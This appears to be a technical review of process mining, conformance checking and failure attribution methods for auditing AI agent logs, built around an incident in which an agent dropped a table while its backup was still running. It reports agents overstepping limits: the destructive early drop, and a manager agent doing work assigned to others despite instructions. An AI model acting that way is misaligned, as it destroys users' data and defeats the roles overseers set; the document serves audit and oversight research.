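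The eST² Miner of Folz-Weinstein and colleagues starts from a Petri net without places, in which every activity can occur at any time. It then tests possible places one by one against the runs and keeps those that enough runs satisfy. For example, a place that receives a token from B and supplies it to D enforces the rule that B must precede D. The ten good runs satisfy this place, but the incident run does not, because B does not precede D there and D lacks its token. The miner keeps the place if the auditor requires only 90% of runs to satisfy it, since ten of the eleven (91%) do. If the auditor requires all eleven, the miner discards the place and loses the rule.

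Folz-Weinstein and colleagues also applied the miner to the course records of 355 computer science graduates. When they ordered the courses by exam date, the model put eight courses in a fixed order relative to the bachelor's thesis. When they used partially ordered input, the model showed all eight as concurrent with the thesis. Staff on the project confirmed that students often finish courses while writing their thesis.

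Kourani, Park and van der Aalst compared their merging method with the eST² Miner on two loan logs. The merging method finished within 42 seconds on every version of the logs. The eST² Miner took 145 seconds for the four most frequent activities of the 2012 log and 2,683 seconds for the eight most frequent, and it exceeded the one-hour limit with twelve. The merging method was also more precise wherever both finished, for example with precision of 0.56 against 0.46 for eight activities. However, the eST² Miner received partial orders from a different extraction tool, so part of the difference may come from the input.

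### Labelling unordered pairs before mining

Kourani and colleagues' rule adds one to the count in each direction both when two steps overlapped and when their order is unknown, and the model then shows the two activities as concurrent. An auditor therefore can't tell from the model whether backup and drop overlapped, which would mean that the agent broke the job's rule, or whether the records are just too poor to show their order.

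This can go badly wrong when timestamps are coarse. Suppose the harness recorded only the minute of each step, and every good run of the table job fell within a single minute. All five steps would then be unordered in all ten runs, even if every run made the backup before the drop. The miner would return a model that allows all 120 orders, including a drop before the backup, and the incident run would fit it perfectly.

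Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst (2019), in *Discovering Process Models from Uncertain Event Data*, separate certain from doubtful evidence by recording the minimum and maximum number of times one step could have directly followed another. Suppose D certainly came directly after B in eight runs, and in two more the steps were adjacent but their order is unknown. The count from B to D then lies between 8 and 10, and the count from D to B between 0 and 2. Dividing the minimum by the maximum gives 0.8 and 0, so a threshold of 0.7 keeps the arrow from B to D and removes the one from D to B. An analyst can also display only the uncertain part of the process. Pegoraro and colleagues demonstrated the method on an artificial log of 100 traces but did not measure its accuracy because no suitable measures existed.

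The method does not solve the auditor's problem on its own. It treats each event as an instant at an unknown time within a range, so a backup entered as lasting from second 2 to second 41 would be treated as happening instantaneously at some point between them. If the backup overlapped with the drop, the result would show only that their order is uncertain.

The auditor therefore has to label each unordered pair as overlapping or order unknown before mining, while the evidence for the label is still available. The miner can then count the two cases separately. Suppose that across eleven runs, B immediately preceded D in seven, the order is unknown in three, and the two overlapped in one. The 2026 rule would combine these into 11 from B to D and 4 from D to B, which looks like a habit of dropping tables early. Separate counts show one proven overlap, in the run that lost the data, and three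 runs whose server records are worth looking for.

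## Experiments with process mining and dependency graphs on agent logs

None of the three tests of the 2026 POWL miner used agent logs, but other researchers have applied older algorithms to such logs. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 built models from many agent runs, as an auditor would to establish an agent's usual order of steps. Other researchers examine one failed run at a time and try to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure, often by first turning the log into a dependency graph.

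### Models learned from many runs

The four studies had different aims, none of which was auditing an incident. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) was meant to help developers understand why the same input leads to different runs. *COMPASS* (Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth, 2025) used mined models to improve an agent's prompt. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) turned repeated runs into fixed workflows that need fewer calls. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) predicted an agent's next step and whether its run would fail.

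| Study | Agents | Runs | Model | Can it show concurrency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fournier and colleagues | Three agents sharing a calculation | 290 | Heuristics Miner graph and a causal graph | Yes, in the causal graph |
| Dorsch and colleagues | One agent searching a knowledge graph | 690 per prompt | Map of transitions with percentages | No |
| El Yadouni and Li | Synthetic travel dialogues; an agent using everyday apps | 3,350 and 168 | Dependency graph built from arguments | Yes, as calls with no path of arrows between them |
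| Cho and colleagues | Coding, web, desktop, customer-service and other agents | About 32,000 in 12 datasets | Finite-state machine | No |

Fournier and colleagues ran their three agents repeatedly on the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. A manager was supposed to delegate, a second agent to break up expressions, and a third to do the arithmetic with tools. The researchers combined the agent's name and the tool's name into one activity, so the process model showed which agent called which tool. In most runs the manager did arithmetic itself. In a few, the language model added parentheses to the sum, which has none, and the calculating agent called a tool to evaluate them. The manager stopped using tools only after the researchers had both emptied its tool list and tightened its instructions.

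An auditor would want to know that an agent had acted outside its role, but this finding does not depend on the order of the steps, and a count of calls per agent would also have revealed it. The causal graph added detail about where the runs diverged. For example, after the calculating agent had divided, either that agent or the manager did the addition. A language model compared this split with the agents' instructions and found a sentence that set the order of the operations, but nothing that specified which agent should perform them.

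The study also estimates that an analyst needs more than 298 runs that reach a split to have a 95% chance of seeing a branch that occurs in 1% of runs. Only 122 of the 290 runs reached this split.

Dorsch and colleagues asked their agent 69 questions ten times each. The agent could search for an entry in the knowledge graph, read its description, or write a query. In runs the agent classed as failures, it went straight from searching to querying 14% of the time, against 9% in runs it classed as successes. The researchers then added rules to the prompt that discouraged this shortcut, and its frequency across all runs fell from 10% to 5%. Answers improved for questions that required following one, two or three links in the graph, but got slightly worse for questions that required four.

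COMPASS also supports compliance rules, such as "no query before a search", which resemble the rules an auditor would check. But its first comparison separated good runs from bad ones by the agent's own verdict, which is weak evidence. In a later round, the researchers also used the measured quality of the answers.

The study by Cho and colleagues is much larger. Its models fitted new runs almost perfectly, with an average of at least 99.7% of steps matching in each dataset, but failed runs fitted about as well as successful ones. As a predictor of failure, fit scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Other features raised the score to between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the dataset. These included how often a run visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how unusual its transitions were. A good fit therefore gives an auditor little reason to think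 a run went well, as the incident run in the table job already showed.

On three customer-service benchmarks, Cho and colleagues built a finite-state machine from one language model's runs and replayed another model's runs on it. On average, 96% to 99% of the steps fitted. An auditor who has few earlier runs of the model involved may therefore be able to learn the usual order of steps from a different model's runs with the same tools and tasks. The failure predictors transferred less well, with an average score of 0.79 on other models' runs, compared with 0.88 on runs of the same model.

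### Parallel steps in the mined models

A finite-state machine is in one state at a time, and in the version Cho and colleagues use, each state records only the last activity. This makes the machine equivalent to a directly-follows graph, so it cannot distinguish concurrency from repetition, and it accepts runs that skip a step, such as L B D N in the table job.

Cho and colleagues tested how often the machines detect a skipped step by deleting single steps from real runs. The machines rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered runs, depending on the dataset.

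When the researchers instead swapped two neighbouring entries, the machines rejected 93% to 100% of the runs. The logs contain messages and results as well as tool calls, and many neighbouring entries are a request and its result, or a question and its answer. These pairs have a fixed order regardless of whether the tool calls could be reordered, so the high rejection rate may not mean that agents rarely perform steps in either order.

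Some parallel calls may be lost before mining starts because the method turns each message into one activity. A message that requests three tools at once becomes a single symbol.

Cho and colleagues also tried three algorithms that can represent concurrency and reported results for ten datasets:

| Algorithm | Fit | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha algorithm | 0.05–0.63 | 0.00–0.33 |
| Heuristics Miner | 0.95–1.00 | 0.20–0.80 |
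| Inductive Miner | About 1.00 | 0.10–0.46 |

The alpha algorithm failed because it cannot handle noise or skipped steps. The other two produced models that fitted nearly everything in the logs, but mostly with low precision, so the models also allowed much that the agents never did. Cho and colleagues call these "flower models" because they let activities occur in almost any order. An auditor could take such a model as evidence that most steps are concurrent, when the algorithm has only failed to find a structure.

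Precision was measured differently for the finite-state machines, which rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled runs from the main datasets. Shuffling a long run almost always creates a pair of neighbouring steps that never occurred in the training data, and any directly-follows graph rejects a run with such a pair. The high rejection rate is therefore not evidence that a finite-state machine is better than a concurrent model at detecting a realistic violation.

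The causal graph of Fournier and colleagues can express concurrency through AND gateways, which split a path into branches that must all occur. Their arithmetic task would have been a good test of these gateways because its dependencies are known. The division needs the result of the multiplication, and the subtraction needs the results of the addition and the division, but the addition doesn't depend on the multiplication or the division. Fournier and colleagues don't report comparing the gateways with these dependencies. They also told the agents to multiply, divide, add and subtract in that order, so even a consistent order in the log would not have shown which steps depended on others.

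### Dependencies from the arguments of calls

El Yadouni and Li's TraceCompiler uses data from a single run rather than variation between runs. It draws an arrow from call *a* to call *b* only if an argument of *b* contains a value that only *a* could have supplied. Like AgentTrails, it looks for reused values, but it also tries to rule out every other source, such as the user's request, a default setting or another earlier call. If it cannot, it marks the link as suspected and does not restrict the order of the two calls. Calls without a proven link may run in parallel.

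To measure how well this works, the researchers used synthetic travel dialogues whose correct plans exist as program code. The code shows which calls used which results and gives 15,775 true dependencies. They hid the names that would have revealed the source of each value, but kept a token that showed when the same value appeared again. They then compared a simple program based on their rule with two methods that use only the order of the calls:

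| A dependency exists if | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| the calls are neighbours | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| the calls are neighbours in at least 60% of similar runs | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| the later call reuses a value, attributed to the latest possible source | 0.93 | 0.94 |

About 42% of neighbouring calls had no dependency between them. Requiring a pair of calls to recur across runs, which is the same kind of measure the Heuristics Miner uses, barely helped to identify dependencies. These results support the warning that neither the position of calls in a log nor a regular order establishes that one call influenced another, although dialogues generated from templates may be more regular than real runs.

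The third method's advantage is harder to interpret. It had information that the other two lacked, and El Yadouni and Li found that a repeated token almost always marked a true dependency. The program therefore had to determine where a value came from, but rarely whether a dependency existed. As a result, the test barely measures how well the method can help an auditor determine whether two calls were independent. Ruling out other sources, the rule's main idea, also contributed little. It left an average of 8.2 possible sources, and picking one of these at random instead of the latest lowered precision from 0.93 to 0.40.

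A second test used 168 runs of an agent in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The program found 97% of 563 links between logins and later calls, with a precision of 99%. But the login tokens were hidden in the logs, and the researchers had filled them in using a rule similar to the program's, so they call the result a self-consistency check rather than independent evidence.

Two case studies show how the full system, which relies on a language model, uses such links. The first task was to request money through a payment app. Three runs had taken 34 calls, and the compiled workflow needed 11. El Yadouni and Li also built the workflow from each pair of runs and tried it on the remaining one. Across the three combinations, it passed 15 of 21 tests. The second task was to update a playlist from a to-do list. The system detected that the searches for individual songs could run in parallel,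 but it stopped without producing a workflow because the logs did not show whether the agent should add or remove the songs.

The researchers also had to withdraw a claim about the payment task. The agent had looked up recipients in two ways, and the researchers had concluded that the task needed both. When they executed each alternative, one was enough for all three runs. A log records only the path an agent took, so it cannot show whether another path would have worked. An auditor who infers from ten good runs that a step is necessary could make the same mistake.

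In the table job, the rule would miss that the drop depends on the backup, as AgentTrails' matching does, so a workflow that relied only on these arrows could run both steps at the same time.

### Finding the decisive step in a failed run

Failure attribution starts from a run that is known to have failed. Much of the research uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Human annotators agreed on the responsible agent and step over several rounds. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the runs into 126 from automatically designed teams and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose runs are usually longer.

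An error is *decisive* if correcting it would have made the run succeed. If there are several, the benchmark counts the earliest as the root cause:

*t*\* = min { *t* : correcting step *t* makes the run succeed }

A method's agent accuracy is the share of runs for which it names the right agent, and its step accuracy is the share for which it names exactly the right step. Naming the step is much harder. When Wang, Wu and colleagues gave a language model the whole log and asked for both, it named the right agent in 50% of the hand-built system's runs but the right step in only 5%.

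CHIEF first has a language model divide the run into subtasks and describe what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. The model then adds arrows between subtasks, agents and steps. Next, it writes down what each subtask should have achieved and works backwards from the end to find where the results fell short. Finally, it tries to separate original errors from their consequences, and discards errors that the agents later corrected.

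The researchers tested parts of the system separately. These figures come from tests in which the methods also received the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Automatic: agent | Automatic: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 50.0% | 5.2% | 61.1% | 13.5% |
| Graph only | 37.9% | 19.0% | 66.7% | 24.6% |
| Graph and backward search | 51.7% | 22.4% | 61.1% | 34.1% |
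| Graph and separation of causes | 50.0% | 22.4% | 65.1% | 27.0% |
| Full CHIEF | 77.6% | 29.3% | 76.8% | 52.0% |

The graph helped the model locate the step in both groups, but in the longer runs it made the model worse at naming the agent. Wang, Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra structure overwhelmed the model. Only the complete system did well on both measures. The table doesn't include a version with the backward search and the separation of causes but without the graph, so it is unclear how much the complete system depends on the graph.

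FAMAS, which doesn't use a causal graph, repeats the failed task many times and looks for statistical differences between the runs. It did better than CHIEF on one measure, finding the exact step in 41.4% of the hand-built system's runs against CHIEF's 29.3%, but it needed nearly eight times as many tokens. The gap is only seven of 58 runs, so chance may explain some of it. Still, the result suggests that comparing many runs of a task, as process mining does, can help find the cause of a failure in one of them.

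Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) test removing the graph more directly in *DeFA*, which builds two graphs. The first shows how steps used earlier instructions, results and data. A language model uses it to pick out suspicious steps, then builds a second graph that traces where each error came from and what it affected. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the agents reported a wrong total at step 19. DeFA connected the three steps and correctly traced the error to step 16, since the table retrieved at step 12 included the missing film.

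With the language model GLM-5.2, DeFA named the right agent in 72.3% of all 184 runs and the right step in 52.7%. The best competing results in the same test were 63.6% and 43.5%. (CHIEF was not among the competitors. Its results without access to the correct answer work out at about 70% and 40% over all runs, but with a different language model.) Removing parts of DeFA had large effects:

| Version of DeFA | Right step on the shortlist | Agent | Step |
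|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.2% | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Without the dependency graph | 77.7% | 58.2% | 42.4% |
| Without the error graph | 78.8% | 56.5% | 40.8% |
| Without either graph | 73.4% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Same shortlist, without the error graph's arrows | 83.2% | 57.1% | 40.2% |

The graphs improved both the shortlist and the final choice. When the right step was on the shortlist, the complete system chose it 63% of the time, compared with 50% without the graphs. The last row is especially informative because only the final choice could change. But the researchers removed the written explanations along with the arrows, so some of the loss may come from the missing text about what went wrong rather than the missing structure.

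The graphs also helped less with finding the right part of the log. A plain prompt with GLM-5.2 came within three steps of the right one in 68.5% of runs, compared with 71.7% for DeFA. An auditor who reads the surrounding steps anyway may gain little from the graphs.

Long runs remain difficult. DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time in runs of 33 to 130 steps, and the long coding runs that Yu and colleagues studied averaged 266 tool calls. DeFA did better on 300 text-based runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with deliberately inserted errors, where it identified the correct agent 85.4% of the time and the correct step 80.3% of the time. The plain prompt also found the correct step in 69.7% of these runs, so much of the improvement over the older benchmark is due to easier cases.

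### Runs with several errors

Real incidents often involve several errors, but CHIEF and DeFA each look for only one. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) uses benchmarks that allow several errors per run. Its graph connects types of error rather than individual steps. For example, it might record that formatting errors tend to lead to agents losing track of earlier information.

The method resembles process discovery because it learns these connections from many runs. For two types of error *A* and *B*, it measures how often *A* came first:

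Prec(*A*, *B*) = runs in which *A* first occurred before *B* / runs in which both occurred

The method leaves out runs in which error types *A* and *B* first occurred at the same step, since they don't show which came first. It also requires *B* to be more common in runs with *A* than in runs without it. To test some of the resulting arrows, the researchers had a language model correct an error of type *A* and continue the run, then checked whether *B* disappeared.

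These continuations kept all later tool results unchanged, so they can reveal an error that spread through an agent's reasoning, but not one that spread through the outside world. In the table job, correcting the early drop would still leave an incomplete backup in the log, even if waiting would have let the backup finish.

A language model first reads the log with the whole graph and lists the errors it finds, then rereads the log for further errors that the graph suggests. On TRAIL, a benchmark with errors marked at individual steps, this method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for naming error types (a weighted F1 from 0 to 100) from 33.5 to 42.1 on general-assistant tasks and from 26.7 to 39.0 on coding tasks. Most other models improved too, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 37.1 to 30.3 on the assistant tasks. Even with the graph, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy for naming both the type and the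 location of an error was only 15% on the assistant tasks and 2% on the coding tasks.

Hou and colleagues ran a control that the tests of CHIEF and DeFA lack, in which they replaced the learned arrows with 12 random ones. On the assistant tasks, four of five open-weight models did worse with the random arrows than with the learned graph, so the graph's content mattered, not just its presence. How the models used the graph also mattered. Supplying the learned graph in a single reading gave worse results than the two-stage method in 14 of 15 comparisons, and sometimes worse results than supplying no graph.

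The main results have a weakness, since the researchers built the graph from all the annotated runs, including those they tested on. When they held out a fifth of the runs, the graph still improved results in all four comparisons, by 2 to 12 points.

### What these tests can establish about parallel steps

The gains from dependency graphs do not show that the graphs handle parallel steps correctly. Wang, Wu and colleagues define a run as a sequence in which exactly one agent acts at each moment. This definition suits teams whose agents take turns, but it excludes overlapping steps. DeFA's tests on Who&When Pro cover eight agent frameworks, but Deng and colleagues do not report whether any steps overlapped or how accurate DeFA was when they did. A proper test would need runs that record when each step started and ended, including runs that failed only because two steps overlapped.

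The graphs also depend on the order of the log. In DeFA, every arrow points from an earlier entry to a later one. In the incident run, the log sorted by start time is L B V D N. If the drop (D) cut the backup (B) short, then D influenced B, but DeFA could not draw that arrow because B comes before D in the log. It could draw an arrow from the drop to the end of the backup if the log had separate entries for the backup's start and end, because the drop came before the end.

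DeFA can also pair requests with results by rules such as first in, first out, but this can cause the same mismatches as in the earlier example of two overlapping backups.

The benchmark's correct answer for the root cause also depends on whether the harness orders its log by start time or end time. Suppose again that the drop cut the backup short. Either making the agent wait when it launched the backup or delaying the drop until the backup had finished would have prevented the damage. Both errors are therefore decisive, and the benchmark's rule selects whichever step comes first in the log. That is the backup when the log is ordered by start time, but the drop when it is ordered by end time (L V D N B). If different agents had carried out the two steps, the log's order would also determine which agent was blamed.

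## Checking a rule when the order of steps is uncertain

In the table job, the backup (B) must finish before the drop (D) starts. Whether the incident run passes a simple check of this rule depends on whether the harness lists steps by start time or end time. An auditor needs a check that passes or fails a run only when the evidence establishes whether B finished before D started, and otherwise leaves the result undecided.

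### Checking a single list

The *Process Mining Handbook* (van der Aalst and Carmona, 2022) covers three conformance checking techniques, which compare a trace with a model or a rule. Rule checking tests individual constraints, such as a precedence rule, which allows one activity only after another has occurred. Token replay moves tokens through a Petri net in the order of the trace and reports a deviation if a step lacks a token it needs or if tokens remain at the end. An *alignment* matches the trace, step by step, with the most similar sequence the model allows.

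Sorted by start time, the incident log reads L B V D N (list, back up, verify, drop, notify). It passes all three checks, because the model learned from the good runs allows exactly this list. Sorted by end time, the same run fails, and one of its best alignments is:

| Log | L | V | – | D | N | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | L | V | B | D | N | – |

The first dash marks a step that the model requires at that point but the log lacks. The second marks a step that the log contains where the model does not allow it. Each mismatch has a penalty of 1, so the alignment's total penalty is 2. The handbook converts this total into a fitness score by dividing it by the penalty for matching nothing, which is 10 here (five steps in the log and five in the model), and subtracting the result from 1. The fitness is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, which seems high for a run that lost data. An auditor should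 therefore report which rule failed rather than the score, or give serious deviations a higher penalty.

A plain list can reveal the fault if it has separate entries for starts and ends. There, "B ends" comes after "D starts", which violates a rule that B must end before D starts. The check of L B V D N misses the fault because a single entry stands for 39 seconds of work.

### Three possible verdicts

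If the evidence leaves some events unordered, the auditor has to consider every order that it allows. There are then three possible verdicts:

- The run *kept* the rule if the rule holds in every order.
- The run *broke* the rule if it holds in none.
- The verdict is *open* if it holds in some orders but not in others.

Suppose first that the auditor knows only that L came before B and V, V before D, and D before N. This leaves the four linearisations found earlier:

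| Possible order | Is B before D? |
|---|---|
| L B V D N | Yes |
| L V B D N | Yes |
| L V D B N | No |
| L V D N B | No |

The verdict is open.

The server's times show that the backup (B) and the drop (D) overlapped, which the rule being checked forbids. But if the auditor applies the interval rule to whole steps, the same four lists remain and the verdict still appears open.

The auditor can avoid this mistake by applying the rule to the two events it concerns, the end of B and the start of D. B ended 32 seconds after D started, so the run broke the rule unless the clocks were off by at least that much.

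Whether the run complied also depends on the wording of the rule. If the instructions had required the agent only to *start* the backup before the drop, the same times would show that it complied. "Back up the table, then drop it" could mean that the backup must start first or that it must finish first, so the auditor has to establish which was meant before checking the rule.

### Testing a precedence rule without counting

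Writing out four lists is easy, but a longer run can have far too many. Even counting them is hard. Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that counting the linearisations of a partial order is #P-complete. Dittmer and Pak showed in *Counting Linear Extensions of Restricted Posets* (2018) that this remains true even if no chain of ordered steps is longer than two. The class #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many ways there are to make a logical formula true. A fast exact method for one #P-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and nobody has found one.

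Counting the possible orders is difficult because each choice of a next step affects which steps can follow. A natural method is to try each step that could come first, count the orders of the remaining steps, and add up the results. This method can reuse a count whenever the same steps remain, but with 30 steps there can be hundreds of millions of sets of remaining steps. Random sampling can estimate the total, and *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023) surveys methods for doing so.

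An auditor can test a single precedence rule without counting anything, by drawing an arrow for each proven ordering and looking for a path between the two events. If the rule is that B must end before D starts, a path from the end of B to the start of D means the run followed the rule, and a path in the other direction means the run violated it.

If there is no path between the two steps in either direction, the verdict is open. The auditor could add an arrow either way without creating a loop, and every graph without loops has at least one linearisation, so either order is possible. *Poset probability in two-row partition posets* (2025) puts this in terms of probability. The share of linearisations that place one element before another is strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when the two are incomparable, meaning that no path connects them. Checking for a path is quick even in a run with thousands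 of steps.

When there are several rules, the auditor must also test them together. Suppose a second rule required the agent to notify the owner before backing up the table. In the four lists above, "B before D" and "N before B" are both open, but no list satisfies both, because D came before N. The auditor can detect this by adding the arrows for all the rules at once. If the added arrows create a loop, the run broke at least one rule, even if the evidence doesn't show which.

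### Checking a whole model

Looking for paths is not enough to check a full process model, because the model may also contain choices, loops and optional steps. *Conformance Checking Based on Partially Ordered Event Data* (Lu, Fahland and van der Aalst, 2014) ext
ends alignments to partially ordered traces. The method turns the trace into a Petri net, joins it to the model's net and searches for the alignment with the lowest total penalty for deviations. Where the trace leaves steps unordered, the search can use the order that fits the model best.

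The researchers tested the method on 1,000 simulated hospital runs with a total of 6,590 events. In some experiments they added two steps to each run and removed two others, and in some they shuffled the log. They compared three inputs: the list as logged, the same steps with no order, and a partial order derived from the data that each step read and wrote. The scores combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect (for unaltered runs they cover only the steps matched with the model):

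| Runs | Log order | List as logged | No order | Order from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unaltered | Shuffled | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Altered | Correct | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Altered | Shuffled | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Discarding the logged order improved detection when that order was wrong, but reduced it when the log was correct. With a correct log, the ordinary method found an average of 1.40 of the two added steps per run, but only 0.77 without the order, because the extra freedom let it accept deviations as normal behaviour. Shuffling the log also harmed the order derived from data, because the method takes the direction of each dependency from the log, as AgentTrails does.

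The method finds only the possible order of steps that best fits the model. If even that order has a cost above zero, the run deviated in every possible order. A cost of zero proves only that at least one possible order fits, so the rule may still have been broken.

*Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst, 2020) calculates the lowest and highest cost across the possible orders, developing an approach from *Mining Uncertain Event Data in Process Mining* (2019). The run conforms in every order if both are zero and deviates in every order if both are above zero. If only the lowest is zero, whether the run conforms depends on the actual order.

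The researchers applied this method to records from an intensive care unit in an Italian hospital. One patient's triage had a date but no time. The deviation score was 0 in the best case, where triage took place soon after the patient arrived, and 2 in the worst case, where it took place after the patient had left. Another patient's record had four steps without any timestamps, and its score ranged from 0 to 6.

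For the second patient, the researchers used knowledge from the people who ran the process to narrow the range. Radiology normally takes place between triage and dismissal, so they limited the missing radiology times to that period. This is sensible in routine analysis, but the check then cannot detect a scan that took place after dismissal. An auditor who limited the backup's missing end time to the period before the drop would likewise be assuming the order that the audit is meant to check.

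In simulations, Pegoraro and colleagues altered 30% of events and then made some timestamps uncertain. The uncertain timestamps lowered the best-case deviation score when the alterations had swapped neighbouring steps, but not appreciably when they had added or renamed steps. Uncertain timestamps can therefore hide a wrong order, but an auditor can still establish that a backup was missing.

The calculation can be slow. For models with 20 steps and logs in which 5% of events were uncertain in several ways, listing every possibility took about 1,000 times as long as finding the best case with a Petri net. Methods based on Petri nets can also require searching an enormous number of states, so Siddiqui, van der Aalst and Schuster developed an alternative in *Computing Alignments for Partially-ordered Traces Through Petri Net Unfoldings*.

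### Estimating the likely order

When a verdict is open, an auditor may want to know how likely it is that the run kept the rule. Treating all possible orders as equally likely doesn't give a meaningful answer, because the result depends on which steps are logged and how they are divided, even when the evidence about B and D is the same. In the first example, B comes before D in two of the four possible orders (50%). If the log had left out the notification, B would come before D in two of three (67%). If the auditor instead splits all five steps into starts and ends, B ends before D starts in only six of 28 possible orders (21%).

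Pegoraro and colleagues use the term *strong uncertainty* for cases where the possible values are known but their probabilities are not. They note that a range of possible times does not imply that each time is equally likely.

Van der Aa, Leopold and Weidlich (2020), in *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking*, estimate the probabilities from other runs. For a trace *σ* and a model *M*, they calculate

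*P*(*σ*, *M*) = Σ *P*(*φ*) × conf(*φ*, *M*)

The sum covers every possible order *φ* of the trace. *P*(*φ*) is the estimated probability of that order, and conf(*φ*, *M*) measures how well it fits the model *M*. The researchers tried three ways to estimate *P*(*φ*). One uses how often the whole order occurred in other runs, another uses short sequences of neighbouring steps, and the third uses how often one step came anywhere before another.

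To test these, they simulated 2,000 logs from 500 models and removed the seconds from the timestamps, which left about half of the runs with some uncertain order. They then compared the estimated fitness, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the fitness of the original order:

| Method | Typical error per run | Average error per log |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of neighbouring steps | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| One step anywhere before another | 0.038 | 0.013 |
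| Whole order | 0.042 | 0.015 |
| All orders equally likely | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| Leave out runs with uncertain order | – | 0.023 |

Using pairs of neighbouring steps reduced the error per run by 59% compared with treating all orders as equally likely. For whole logs, treating all orders as equally likely was even worse than leaving out the uncertain runs.

The methods also did well on three real logs, but there the researchers treated the order of entries in the file as the true order. That order may be arbitrary for events with equal timestamps.

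These results concern average fitness over many runs, and the method can fail badly on one unusual run. Suppose the incident log gave B and D the same timestamp, after V and before N. The possible orders are L V B D N and L V D B N. D never came before B in the ten good runs, so all three estimates give the second order a probability of zero. The auditor would conclude that the run kept the rule, even if D had run before B.

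Van der Aa and colleagues warn against using the process model to choose between possible orders, because this would favour the orders that conform to it. Using other runs to choose creates the same bias if nearly all of them followed the rule.

The method also assumes that missing timestamps are unrelated to how the run went. This assumption fails in the table job if the agent launched the backup in the background, because doing so would have kept the backup's end time out of the transcript and also allowed the drop to start before the backup finished.

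A more recent method for agent logs has a similar bias. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, infer a partial order from successful runs in which different language models completed the same task. They report that their method recovers dependencies more accurately than existing process mining methods. To avoid counting linearisations, it calculates the probability of a list one step at a time, giving more probability to steps whose prerequisites are complete, especially those that many later steps depend on. It also divides a small probability *ε* equally among all the remaining steps to allow for errors in the log.

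Suppose this method has learned the usual order of the table job and the analyst sets *ε* to 5%. In L V D N B, the drop and the notification each come before a prerequisite is complete, so their probabilities are only *ε*/3 and *ε*/2. The model therefore makes L V B D N over 2,000 times as likely as L V D N B. This ratio reflects the successful runs, so it is not evidence that the incident run followed the same order. Li and colleagues designed the method to make routine tasks more efficient, and treating such departures as noise makes sense for that purpose.

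Order probabilities are more useful when an auditor is examining many runs, for example to estimate how many followed a rule or to decide which open cases to investigate first. For the incident run, the auditor should leave the verdict open if the order of steps leaves it undecided, and look for a record that settles it.

### Usual practice and binding rules

Pegoraro and colleagues distinguish two main uses of conformance checking: measuring how well a discovered model describes the log, and comparing a log with a *normative* model, which specifies how people or systems are supposed to work. A deviation from a discovered model shows only that a run was unusual. Suppose in all ten good runs the agent also recorded the table's size before making the backup. If the agent recorded it afterwards in another run, that run would deviate from the discovered model but break no rule unless somebody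 had required that order.

An order of steps discovered from logs becomes binding only if someone with authority over the job adopts it, for instance by adding it to the agent's instructions or the operating procedures. An auditor who reports a breach should be able to cite that decision and show that it was in force during the run.

An organisation that adopts a discovered model as rules should first remove any accidental orderings. When the true order is unknown, Li and colleagues recommend keeping a dependency if its estimated probability is at least one third. They accept some unnecessary dependencies because these only slow a workflow down, while a missing one can make it fail. Adopting all these dependencies as rules could forbid harmless orders.

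An auditor can check a rule without a complete model. The handbook describes how researchers have translated individual compliance rules into small Petri nets and aligned logs with them. For the table job, a net for "B ends before D starts" would be enough.

According to the handbook, a deviation may also reflect a faulty log or an outdated model. Suppose engineers had replaced the backup tool with one that copies the table instantly and then spends 30 seconds compressing the copy. Waiting for the compression to finish would add no protection for the data. A model discovered from runs with the new tool might show many harmless overlaps between B and D. That would be a good reason to revise the rule, but a run with an overlap would still break it until somebody did.

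## Whether uncertain order prevents attributing responsibility

An auditor who has shown that a run broke a rule still has to find out who is responsible, and uncertain order makes only some parts of that harder. In the incident run, an agent dropped a table (D) while the table's backup (B) was still running. The auditor can identify the agent that requested the drop without knowing the order of the other steps, but to decide whether that agent is responsible, the auditor also has to know what it had read before the request.

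### Six questions about responsibility

| Question | Order the auditor needs | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who performed the act? | Usually none | Call identifiers, credentials |
| Under whose authority? | None, unless permissions changed during the run | Delegation records, access policies |
| Did approval come first? | The approval and the act | Approval record, harness settings |
| What did the model know when it acted? | The entries in its own context | Transcript |
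| What caused the harm? | Sometimes the order of competing acts | Server logs, the damaged data |
| Who could have prevented it? | Usually none, unless someone received a warning | Harness settings, instructions, alerts |

An agent's authority depends on who delegated what to whom. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a record format that stores this chain of delegation. In its example, an automatic trigger sets off an investigation, a payments team delegates it to an agent, and the agent receives permission only to read monitoring data. If that agent had deleted something, an auditor could show, without knowing what else was running at the time, that it had exceeded its authority.

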